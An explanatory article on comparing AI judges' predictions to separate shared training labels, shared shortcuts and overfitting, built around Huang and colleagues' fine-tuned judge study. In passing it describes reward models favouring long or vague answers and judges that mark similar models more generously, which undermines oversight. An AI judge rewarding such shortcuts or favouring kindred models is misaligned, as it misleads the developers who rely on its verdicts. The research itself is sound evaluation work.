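# Comparing AI judges' predictions to test for shared training labels, shared shortcuts and overfitting

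## What comparing judges' predictions is meant to show

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other models. Developers use judges to rank competing systems, to check a system's output while it runs, and to supply the reward signal when they train a new model. Many judges have themselves been trained on examples of graded answers. To investigate what they learned from those examples, researchers can run several judges on the same test items and compare their predictions, meaning the verdicts or scores they give. When judges of very different design return nearly the same verdicts after training on the same examples, some researchers conclude that they all learned one narrow rule. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, based on three judges that agreed more closely with one another than with GPT-4.

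AI judges commonly do two jobs. In pairwise selection, the judge is given a question and two answers and picks the better one. In pointwise grading, it is given one answer and scores it. Huang and colleagues illustrate both with the question of what 1 plus 1 is. A pairwise judge should choose "The result is 2" over "The result is 3", while a pointwise judge scores a single answer from 1 to 5. Pairwise selection is more common, but it needs a second answer. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes using a judge to check each step of an agent's work as the agent takes it, which gives the judge only one answer to grade. Reward models, which developers use to train other models, are pointwise judges that output only a number.

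A prompted judge is a general model that is given instructions but no further training. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, explain its reasoning, and then give a rating from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A fine-tuned judge is an existing model (the base model) that a developer has trained further on a set of verdicts, which changes the model itself. Fine-tuned judges are attractive because they can be small enough to run locally, which helps with privacy and reproducibility. It is less clear whether they also judge better. In the tests reported in *JudgePanel* (2026), specialised judges did not consistently beat general models, even at 70 billion parameters.

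### Making a fine-tuned judge

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same study, divide the work into collecting data, designing a prompt and training. The data consist of instructions, answers to them and evaluations of those answers. Developers usually take the instructions from an existing dataset and have a range of models answer them.

The evaluations, or labels, are the verdicts or scores that a judge is trained on or later tested against. They can come from people or from another model, which is called the teacher. PandaLM, an early fine-tuned judge, was trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts on answers by five models. Auto-J was trained on human preferences. JudgeLM and Prometheus share a teacher, GPT-4, but not a label set, because GPT-4 labelled different questions and answers for each.

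The meaning of "teacher" varies. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes recipes in which the "teacher" writes explanations and verdicts, and the developers sort them by whether the verdict matches a known correct answer. That teacher shapes how the judge argues but does not supply the labels.

Training gives the model an instruction with one or two answers and adjusts its weights to make the labelled verdict more likely. Reward models usually learn from pairs as well. If a reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the standard Bradley-Terry formula sets the probability that the first answer wins at 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)), and training raises that probability when the label favours the first answer.

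A bare verdict records which answer won but not why, so any pattern that reproduces the verdicts will reduce the training error, whether or not the pattern is related to quality.

### Shortcuts and the two senses of overfitting

Suppose a label set contains 1,000 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is labeled better in 800 of them. A judge that always picked the longer answer would match 80% of the labels. Length is then a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the labels in one dataset but is not the quality the judge should assess.

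Real label sets often lean less than that, but even a small lean can be enough for a model to pick up. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets. The longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time in human verdicts on web-based question answering, 59.6% in technical questions ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% in synthetic dialogues. They then trained a reward model on each dataset and measured how its scores tracked length across eight answers to the same prompt. The Pearson correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, were 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The dataset with the weakest lean therefore produced the reward model whose scores tracked length most closely. In all three datasets, the models' most confident predictions followed length, including those that were wrong.

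Length is an awkward example because a longer answer may be better, since it can hold more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the answer's expected true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features of the answer are fixed. By that definition, padding is spurious but an extra relevant fact isn't, even though both make the answer longer.

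"Overfitting" has two meanings in this debate. The older one is memorisation, where the judge learns accidents of single training items. For example, an annotator clicks the wrong button on one pair, and the judge sees that pair so many times in training that it reproduces the mistake. Memorisation doesn't help with new items, so it shows up as higher accuracy on the training items than on new items made in the same way (in-domain items).

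The other meaning is dataset-specific fit, where the judge learns patterns that hold throughout one dataset or format but not outside it. Such a judge does well on new in-domain items but fails on items made differently, called out-of-domain items. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but performed at chance once the shapes moved.

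Geirhos and colleagues reserve "overfitting" for rules that already fail on new in-domain items, and they treat position in this example as a shortcut. Huang and colleagues use the word more broadly. They call their judges overfitted even though those judges score well on in-domain tests, so the term is more naturally read there as dataset-specific fit. Shortcuts and dataset-specific fit overlap, but each can occur without the other. A judge that can only choose between two answers, and fails when asked for a score, has fitted its format without necessarily using any cue about the answers. And a cue such as length may predict the labels in many datasets, in which case changing the dataset won't expose it.

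### The reasoning of the test

Two judges trained on the same labels should learn the same rule and so give the same verdicts. The test uses this reasoning in reverse, taking similar verdicts as evidence that the judges learned a common rule from the labels.

Researchers commonly measure similarity with the Pearson correlation for scores and F1 for verdicts. F1 treats one judge's verdicts as the answer key. For a given verdict, it combines the share of the other judge's uses of that verdict that match the key with the share of the key's uses that the other judge matches.

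Models trained on the same labels can still learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on one set of labels for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on test items from the same domain as the training data, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences with subject and object swapped. On those items, a model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

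Reward models show something similar. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size on the same data, varying only the random seeds, and found that their in-domain accuracies differed by about a point. But when used to pick the best of 16 candidate answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with the same data and the same frozen base model still gave substantially different scores to the same answers. Shared labels do seem to produce some similarities. Eisenstein and colleagues also found replies that every reward model in a group rated highly, including one that was long-winded and beside the point. But models trained on the same labels can learn different rules,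 so disagreement between them wouldn't show that their labels differed.

Running the argument backwards adds two more gaps. One lies between verdicts and rules, because different rules can give the same verdicts on a particular test set. *JudgmentBench* (2026) supplies a striking case. Its researchers built pairs of outputs with a known better member, and in 99.3% of the original human comparisons the better output was also the longer one. On those pairs, a judge with a perfect eye for quality and a judge that only counts words would agree 99.3% of the time. (The human annotators, for comparison, preferred the better output in 66.9%.)

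Judges that share a rule also may not have learned it from the same labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on one collection of preference data and three commercial models that they only prompted. Both groups favoured vague answers more often than people did. The labels used to train the four reward models are not an obvious source of that tendency in the prompted judges.

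Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence that they share training labels if judges without common labels often agree too. Suppose 95% of judge pairs with common labels reach some level of agreement, and 80% of pairs without common labels also reach it. Observing that level then multiplies the odds of common labels by 95/80, or about 1.2, which barely changes them. If only 10% of the pairs without common labels reached it, the factor would be 9.5.

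### Three conclusions that need separate evidence

When judges give similar verdicts, people may conclude that the judges were trained on the same labels (shared supervision), that they use the same shortcut, or that they have overfitted. Huang and colleagues move from "the same set of supervision" to overfitting within two paragraphs. All three conclusions can be true at once, or any one can be true alone. In each of the following invented cases, two judges agree on 90 of 100 test pairs.

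In the first case, two judges share only their supervision. Both train on the same 10,000 labels from pharmacists, who marked which of two answers gives the correct dose of a drug. Correct answers in this set aren't longer, tidier or more confident than wrong ones. Both judges learn to check the dose, and both do just as well on questions from a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data. They agree because they are mostly right, and neither uses a shortcut or overfits in either sense.

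Establishing that judges share training labels requires the training records. Researchers who trained the judges themselves already know whether the labels were shared, but not whether the shared labels caused the agreement. Finding out requires a comparison with judges built from the same base models but trained on different labels for the same task. If those judges also agree on 90 pairs, the particular label set explains little of the agreement.

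Suppose two prompted judges come from different companies and neither was trained on verdicts for the task. Both favour longer answers, whatever the subject, and one answer is much longer in most of the 100 test pairs. The judges share a shortcut but no supervision, and they have no training verdicts to overfit. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly similar real case. Three leading models, prompted to grade legal analyses, were consistent with one another but agreed only weakly with trained human annotators. This fits a shared shortcut, but it also fits other explanations, because nobody altered a cue to test whether the grades would change.

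Showing that judges share a shortcut requires changing the cue without changing the quality of what they judge, and seeing whether their verdicts change. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, did this with judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step that went wrong. In 310 of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step, an accident of how the benchmark's makers had planted the errors. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two base models on these labels, twice each, and all four judges scored between 99.7% and 100%. Each missed at most one log, so any two agreed on at least 309 of the 311. Four judges that compared the steps could have produced the same figures. But when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the stopping point but not the error, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points,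 while prompted judges lost at most 9.

Two judges could both overfit without sharing any training labels or cues. One might be trained on 300 verdicts about medical answers and the other on 300 verdicts about contracts, from different annotators. If both train for too long, each repeats its own training labels, including the mistakes, and does worse on new items of the same kind. In this example, the 100 test pairs are easy, most of them a sensible answer beside a garbled one, so the two judges agree on 90.

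The evidence for this conclusion comes from comparing one judge's results on different data. The test for memorisation compares training items with new in-domain items, and the test for dataset-specific fit compares in-domain items with out-of-domain ones. Singh and colleagues ran comparisons close to both, each within a single judge, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer so that the right verdict was clear. Their judges were somewhat less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions seen in training. Most also did worse on answers from newer, stronger models than on answers from the older models whose answers they had trained on.

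## The study that trained three judges on the same labels

Huang and colleagues released their study as a preprint in March 2024 and published it in July 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Most of it tests JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, four fine-tuned judges released by other groups. All four did well on their own test sets and much worse elsewhere. To find out why, the researchers trained new judges on the same four label sets. The comparison of predictions comes from that part of the study.

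### The three judges

Huang and colleagues trained three judges on each label set. The first is Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, trained to generate its verdict as text. It keeps its original output layer, or head, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The second judge also starts from Vicuna-7B, but with a new, untrained head that can only output a verdict or a score. The third puts the same kind of head on DeBERTaV3-large, a descendant of BERT that processes text but doesn't generate it and is about one-twentieth the size of Vicuna-7B.

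The two Vicuna judges had the same prompt template and training settings, according to a preprint version of the study, *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), so any gap between them comes from the head or from chance. DeBERTa had the same learning rate and also went through the data three times, but it could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each item, while Vicuna could read 2,048.

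This design keeps the labels fixed and varies the model and whether it writes or only classifies. If a large model's language ability helped it judge, the Vicuna judge that writes should beat the one that only classifies, and both should beat DeBERTa by a clear margin.

### Where the labels came from

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) built the first label set in *JudgeLM*. They took 105,000 questions from public instruction collections and gathered answers from 11 open models. For each question, they drew two answers at random and had GPT-4 score both. The answer with the higher score won, and equal scores made a tie. They used 100,000 items for training and 5,000 for testing. They checked and re-annotated the test items to bring them in line with human preference, but their results still describe the test labels as GPT-4's.

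For the dataset in *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) had five models of about 7 billion parameters answer instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and GPT-3.5 compared the answers in pairs. GPT-3.5 tended to favour answers by their position, so the researchers discarded every pair on which its verdict changed when they swapped the order. That left 300,000 training items. Three trained annotators, rather than GPT-3.5, labelled the test set, and the researchers kept about 1,000 of its 2,500 items after dropping those on which the annotators diverged widely.

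The Auto-J set is far smaller. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) started from public datasets in which people had picked the better of two answers. GPT-4 compared the same answers and explained its choice, and the researchers kept its judgment only where it matched the human one, which left 3,436 pairs. They added 960 single answers that GPT-4 rated without this check. Huang and colleagues list the labels as human, which fits the pairs but not the single ratings. The test set has 1,392 pairs with human labels, 24 for each of 58 kinds of task.

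In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wrote 50 scoring rubrics, had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000, and then had it write 20 instructions for each rubric. For every instruction, GPT-4 wrote five answers, one meant to earn each score from 1 to 5, along with feedback to justify the score. The intended score is the label, so the 100,000 labels record the score GPT-4 was aiming for when it wrote each answer, not a reader's judgment of the result.

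Prometheus has two test sets, one with the training rubrics and one with 50 new rubrics. Huang and colleagues call the second out-of-domain. But GPT-4 wrote the answers in both sets the same way it wrote the training answers, so the second set tests judges on new criteria more than on a new kind of item.

### How closely the judges agreed

Huang and colleagues give agreement figures for two of the four test sets. On the JudgeLM test, they computed F1 between each pair of judges, with 100 meaning identical verdicts:

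| | Vicuna, writing | Vicuna, classifying | DeBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing | 100 | 83.27 | 82.74 | 64.96 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 83.27 | 100 | 84.51 | 64.29 |
| DeBERTa | 82.74 | 84.51 | 100 | 65.03 |
| GPT-4 | 64.96 | 64.29 | 65.03 | 100 |

On the Prometheus test, where the judges give scores, they used the Pearson correlation:

| | Vicuna, writing | Vicuna, classifying | DeBERTa | GPT-4 |
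|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing | 1.0 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| Vicuna, classifying | 0.961 | 1.0 | 0.977 | 0.627 |
| DeBERTa | 0.954 | 0.977 | 1.0 | 0.623 |
| GPT-4 | 0.630 | 0.627 | 0.623 | 1.0 |

In both tables the trained judges are much closer to one another than to GPT-4. The closest pair is the Vicuna classifier and DeBERTa, which share a type of head but not a base model. The two Vicuna judges are slightly further apart. Rounding may be part of the reason on the Prometheus test, since a judge that writes whole numbers can't match another judge's decimals exactly. The differences between these pairs are small and come from single training runs.

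The same study also reports how well each judge matched the labels. The "released" column shows the score of each of the four published judges on its own test set. The Prometheus rows are Pearson correlations, and the Auto-J row is percentage agreement with the human labels.

| Test | Vicuna, writing | Vicuna, classifying | DeBERTa | Released | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, accuracy (%) | 82.44 | 82.16 | 81.30 | 82.39 | 84.24 |
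| JudgeLM, F1 | 71.77 | 70.07 | 68.34 | 72.97 | 72.83 |
| PandaLM, accuracy (%) | 72.37 | 70.87 | 72.27 | 68.97 | 75.78 |
| PandaLM, F1 | 60.78 | 60.34 | 51.75 | 60.95 | 71.51 |
| Auto-J | 47.6 | 46.8 | 31.7 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| Prometheus, training rubrics | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.742 |
| Prometheus, new rubrics | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.869 | 0.743 |

The trained judges agree with one another more than with the labels. On the Prometheus test, they correlate at 0.954 or more with each other but at no more than 0.846 with the labels. On the JudgeLM test, their F1 scores are 83 to 85 against one another but only 68 to 72 against the labels. Their accuracies of 81% to 82% against the labels look close to the F1 scores between judges, but accuracy and F1 are different measures. Some gap is to be expected if the labels are noisy, because noise lowers every judge's agreement with the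 labels without lowering the judges' agreement with one another.

### GPT-4 as the comparator

Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, to judge the same items. It had no training on any of the four label sets. But GPT-4 had also supplied the labels for both test sets in the agreement tables, so GPT-4-1106 is closer to a later version of the teacher, and one might expect it to reproduce the labels almost perfectly.

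GPT-4 doesn't fully match the labels on the JudgeLM test, and a likely reason is its own inconsistency. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge their test pairs in both orders, its verdict stayed the same for 85.82% of them. A later version of GPT-4 matches 84.24% of the labels, which is about what one would expect given that inconsistency, even before counting the labels that the researchers changed by hand.

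The way GPT-4 made the labels matters more on the Prometheus test. Each label is the score GPT-4 was told to aim for when it wrote the answer. Kim and colleagues point out that comparing these labels with the scores GPT-4 gives when it reads the answers lowers its consistency with itself, and their results support this. On three other test sets, where the labels were scores GPT-4-0613 gave after reading the answers, new runs of the same model correlated with the labels at 0.925, 0.952 and 0.835. On the Prometheus test, the correlation was 0.742.

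The correlations between GPT-4 and the trained judges were low, around 0.63, partly because they were doing different tasks. GPT-4 graded the answers, while the trained judges had learned to recover the score the writer was aiming at. Two judges trained on other people's grades might well have agreed with GPT-4 more.

It is also unclear which version of GPT-4 this is. Huang and colleagues list correlations of 0.742 and 0.743 for GPT-4-1106, but Kim and colleagues had reported the same figures for GPT-4-0613. The two other correlation measures that Huang and colleagues' preprint gives for each test set also match to three decimals, so they probably copied the row. The agreement table can't have come from Kim and colleagues' paper, because computing it requires GPT-4's score on each item. That table labels the model only as GPT-4, so the 0.742 and the 0.63 may describe different versions.

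The published paper added accuracy results for two more prompted models, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model that the paper calls GPT-4-mini. They scored almost the same on the JudgeLM test, at 79.23% and 79.17%, and were close on Prometheus, at 0.734 and 0.707 with the training rubrics. These scores don't show whether the two models were right on the same items, and Huang and colleagues didn't include either model in the agreement tables, where GPT-4 is the only judge that hadn't trained on the labels.

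### The exception on Auto-J

DeBERTa did about as well as the Vicuna judges on accuracy in the JudgeLM and PandaLM tests and on correlation in the Prometheus test. On Auto-J it scored 31.7%, while the Vicuna judge that writes out its verdict scored 47.6%. These two judges were trained on the same labels, but the gap in their scores means they disagreed on at least 15.9% of the test items.

Huang and colleagues suggest that many of the Auto-J test items run past 512 tokens, so DeBERTa would have seen only part of them. This is plausible, and if it's right, the exception has little to do with what the judges learned. They don't report how DeBERTa did on the shorter items, which would have been a simple check. Auto-J's smaller training set could also explain the exception. It has a few thousand items, while the other three have at least 100,000, and a small model may need more examples than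 a large one to learn the same task.

They call Auto-J the only exception, but the PandaLM results contain a milder one. DeBERTa's accuracy there is within 0.1 points of the writing Vicuna judge's, but its F1 is nine points lower, so it must have done worse on at least one kind of verdict. There are no agreement figures for either test set, so it's unclear how alike the judges' verdicts were where their scores differed.

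### From shared supervision to overfitting

Huang and colleagues conclude that Vicuna's ability to write hardly helps it to judge, since the classifiers do about as well on most of the test sets. They also conclude that the three judges reach similar verdicts because, despite their different architectures, they are "inherently classifiers fitting to the same set of supervision".

The scores and a further experiment both support the first conclusion fairly well. In that experiment, the researchers trained a JudgeLM-style judge to write an explanation before giving its scores, and its F1 on the JudgeLM test fell from 72.64 to 67.41. Zhu and colleagues had made a similar comparison with a smaller training set and found almost no difference in agreement with the labels.

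Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that fine-tuning on one task with one fixed prompt turns a general model into a task-specific classifier, overfitted to its training data. They use this to explain why the released judges do badly on one another's test sets and score polished wrong answers above plain correct ones. They also argue that the judges have lost the general ability to follow instructions. When told to reason first, JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in their usual format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.17% to 41.14%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 64.36% to 70.67%.

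Some of the study's results fit this explanation less well. The worked examples also lowered GPT-4's score on the same test, from 75.78% to 64.86%. And Auto-J did respond to at least one change of instructions. On SALAD-Bench, where the judge picks the safer of two answers, it scored 71.77% with its original prompt and 86.88% with a prompt about safety.

These tests of prompting used the released judges, but the agreement tables describe the newly trained ones. The difference hardly matters for JudgeLM, because the released JudgeLM-7B has the same base model and labels as the new Vicuna judge that generates text, and their accuracies differ by only 0.05 points. The released Auto-J and Prometheus judges match the new judges less closely. They have 13 billion parameters and a different base model, Llama 2, and both scored higher on their own test sets than any of the three judges that Huang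 and colleagues trained.

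## Choosing which judges to compare

The three judges that Huang and colleagues trained shared more than their training labels. Two of them started from the same base model, all three reached about the same accuracy on most of the tests, and all three judged the same answers in the same format. Each of these shared features could have made their verdicts alike. To find out how much one feature contributes, a researcher needs another judge that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible.

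| Possible cause of agreement | Judge to add |
|---|---|
| Same labels | Same base model and prompt, different labels |
| Same base model or pretraining text | Same labels and prompt, different base model |
| Similar ability | Same base model, labels and prompt, different accuracy (for example, after less training) |
| Same prompt or answer format | Same base model and labels, different prompt or format |

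If agreement stays just as high with the added judge, the cause in that row explains little of it.

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text, much of it from the web. Developers use a lot of the same text, so different base models may have learned many of the same habits. Ability also matters, because judges agree whenever they are both right. Two judges that each get 90 of the same 100 items right must agree on at least 80 of them, even if their training had nothing in common.

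A judge's verdicts can depend heavily on the format it is asked to use. Huang and colleagues gave the JudgeLM test to the released Prometheus judge, which had learned to score single answers. When they asked it to pick the better of two answers, it matched 24.58% of the labels. When they had it score each answer separately and compared the scores, it matched 54.24%. The base model and the labels were the same both times, so the change of format must have altered at least 29% of its verdicts. Coarse scales are another problem, because two judges that give most answers an 8 will often agree, whatever either has learned. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that prompted models asked to rate answers from 1 to 10 tended to give several answers to the same question the same rating.

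### Two base models and two label sets

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the base model, a researcher can train two base models separately on each of two sets of labels for the same items, for example one set from GPT-4 and one from human annotators. This produces four judges. The researcher keeps the prompt, output format and training settings the same for all of them.

Among those four judges, two pairs share only their labels, two share only their base model, two share neither, and none share both. To get pairs that share both, the researcher trains each judge a second time with a new random seed, which changes the order of the training items and the starting values of any new layer. Of the 28 pairs among the resulting eight judges, four share both labels and base model, eight share only labels, eight share only the base model, and eight share neither.

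Both label sets should cover the same items. Otherwise the judges will also have been trained on different questions and answers, and a drop in agreement could come from those texts rather than the labels.

The figures below are invented values of Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance.

| Invented example | Same labels | Different labels |
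|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Different base model | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Sharing labels adds 0.35 to agreement in both rows, and sharing a base model adds 0.05 in both columns. The 0.40 between judges that share neither must come from something else, such as easy items, similar ability, the common prompt, or overlap between the two label sets. Judges that share both and differ only in seed agree at 0.80, so that is the practical ceiling. Sharing labels accounts for less than half of the 0.75 between judges that share only labels, but a researcher who had only that figure might attribute all of it to the labels.

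The effect of sharing labels can depend on whether the judges also share a base model. Suppose the judges that share only their labels had reached 0.45 instead of 0.75. Sharing labels would then add 0.35 between judges with the same base model but only 0.05 between judges with different ones, so no single number would describe its effect. The two base models would have learned different things from the same labels.

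The 0.35 also depends on which two label sets the researcher chose. If GPT-4 and the annotators gave the same label to 95% of the training items, switching between the sets would change little, and the judges would agree across the columns even if they had all learned their rules from labels. The results should therefore include how often the two label sets agree. They should also include the variation between seeds, because a difference as small as 0.05 could disappear when the researcher retrains the judges. The 28 pairs are not independent experiments, because each judge appears in seven of them.

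Matching judges for ability takes more care, because each group will look more able than the other when scored against the labels it was trained on, whether those came from GPT-4 or the annotators. The researcher therefore needs a third standard, such as questions with a known correct answer. Format is simpler to test, since the researcher can repeat the design with a second prompt or a different type of output.

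### The judges missing from the study

Huang and colleagues filled only one column of this design. On the JudgeLM test, their F1 scores fit into it as follows:

| | Same labels | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 83.27 | no judge |
| Different base model | 82.74 and 84.51 | no judge |

Among the judges trained on the same labels, the two Vicuna judges agreed no more closely with each other than they did with DeBERTa, so sharing a base model seems to have added little agreement on this test. (The comparison isn't exact, because the two Vicuna judges have different heads.) Measuring the effect of the labels would also require pairs of judges trained on different labels, and neither of the study's agreement tables includes any.

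GPT-4 is the only judge available to take its place, with an F1 of about 65. It is much larger than the trained judges, had different training, and worked from a prompt. Any of these differences, or the labels, could explain the gap of about 18 points. Ability is a less likely explanation, since GPT-4-1106 matched the test labels only slightly more often than the trained judges did.

The researchers had already trained twelve judges, including some that could have filled the empty column. Three of the four label sets include pairwise verdicts. The researchers could have run the Vicuna judge trained on PandaLM's labels on the JudgeLM test and compared its verdicts with those of the Vicuna judge trained on JudgeLM's labels, which has the same base model and size. PandaLM's labels are for different questions and answers than JudgeLM's, so this comparison would mix the effect of the labels with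 the effect of the items, but it would still leave far fewer possible explanations than the comparison with GPT-4 does.

The published accuracies don't determine how often two judges gave the same verdict. On the JudgeLM test, the released Auto-J judge, which was trained on different labels and built on a different base model, matched 77.79% of the labels. The new Vicuna judge that writes its verdicts matched 82.44%. The two could have given the same verdict on as few as 60% of the items, if they were never wrong on the same item, or on as many as 95%.

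### Agreement without shared judging labels

Research on the errors of general models suggests that agreement in that empty column could be high. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, against 13% at random.

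Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because question writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, and two models can choose the same tempting answer without having any training in common. When comparing judges, though, the size of this agreement matters more than its source, because the agreement would exist even if the judges shared no judging labels.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what a judge does. They subtracted human ratings from each model's ratings and correlated what was left. They then ran a regression on each of the three datasets to see which features of a pair went with more similar errors:

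| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| First model more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
| Second model more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Both more accurate, in addition | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

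"More accurate" here means one standard deviation more accurate. The Hugging Face regression included features that the table leaves out. The company effect on résumés was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

On Helm, accuracy affects agreement more than sharing a company does. Two models of average accuracy from the same company have a predicted agreement of 0.62, while two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation above average have 0.74. The order is reversed on Hugging Face, where two strong but unrelated models have a predicted agreement of 0.45 and two average models that share both company and architecture have 0.54. Using a comparison judge that differs only in its maker, or only in its accuracy, could therefore miss the larger cause of agreement.

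The models' errors on the résumés correlated at about 0.65, even though, as far as anyone has reported, the models had no shared set of verdicts to learn from. Some of this correlation may come from noise in the human ratings, since the same noise affects every model's measured error.

It can be hard to know whether two models are unrelated. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got roughly 3,100 questions wrong, about 22% of the test, and they chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87%). Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. By the same measure, two Llama models from Meta matched on 97%, and one of those very likely builds on the other's language model. Google's and Writer's models matched even more closely, which is hard to explain without a common origin. A researcher who needs judges with different base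 models is safer with open models whose history is documented.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined more directly how similarity between models relates to ability. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Their similarity measure counts shared mistakes and removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

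Two strong judges may therefore agree because they make the same mistakes, as well as because they are both right. This makes a weak judge a poor control for a strong one. Suppose a researcher trains two strong judges on one label set and a weak judge on another, and finds that the weak judge disagrees with both. The disagreement may be due to the weak judge's lower ability rather than its different labels.

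The same study also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from a range of models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model got more of the same questions right when they were multiple choice (51% against 41%). After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. They note that this doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, which would require a way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

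### What reward models keep from their base

Research on reward models is the best place to look for experiments that vary the base model and the labels separately, because developers train many reward models on public preference data. The results depend on what the researchers measured.

Eisenstein and colleagues varied the base model as little as possible. Their 25 reward models for each task came from five pretraining runs of one model, which differed only in the random seed and in the sample drawn from one collection of web text. They recorded how often two reward models chose the same answer out of two. For the largest size in the experiment:

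| Task | Same pretraining run | Different runs | Difference above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 85.9% | 78.1% | 0.16 |
| Dialogue | 86.0% | 81.2% | 0.10 |

The last column gives the difference on a kappa-like scale, taking 50% as chance. In the invented example, changing the base model lowered agreement by 0.05. Here, changing only the pretraining seed lowered it by two to three times as much, although the architecture, text collection and labels stayed the same. The gap in percentage points grew with the number of answers to choose from. With 16 summaries, it was 16.7 points (56.7% against 40.0%).

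Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment contains a hint that shared labels matter, although, like Huang and colleagues' agreement tables, it doesn't compare models trained on different labels. They used reward models to train other models, then checked the results with two evaluators: a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, and PaLM 2, which they only prompted. PaLM 2's ratings showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. The researchers suspect that the larger reward model rated the answers too highly because it had learned from the same preferences. But PaLM 2 also had a different base model and worked from a prompt, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with GPT-4.

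Two more recent studies did train each base model on each dataset. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on either of two preference datasets, with identical settings. They then had each reward model score single words as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher.

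In the run they followed most closely, this gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed over roughly the first third, and then stayed about the same. The size of the dataset mattered, but which dataset they used made little difference. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank substantially only at around 100,000 preferences or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point.

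Rankings of single words are a long way from verdicts on whole answers, so these results can't say how often the reward models would disagree as judges. They do suggest that the amount of training data affects how much of the base model remains. If verdicts behave at all like word rankings, the base model should show most clearly with Auto-J's small training set, which is where DeBERTa and Vicuna came apart. (DeBERTa's shorter reading limit may still be the better explanation.)

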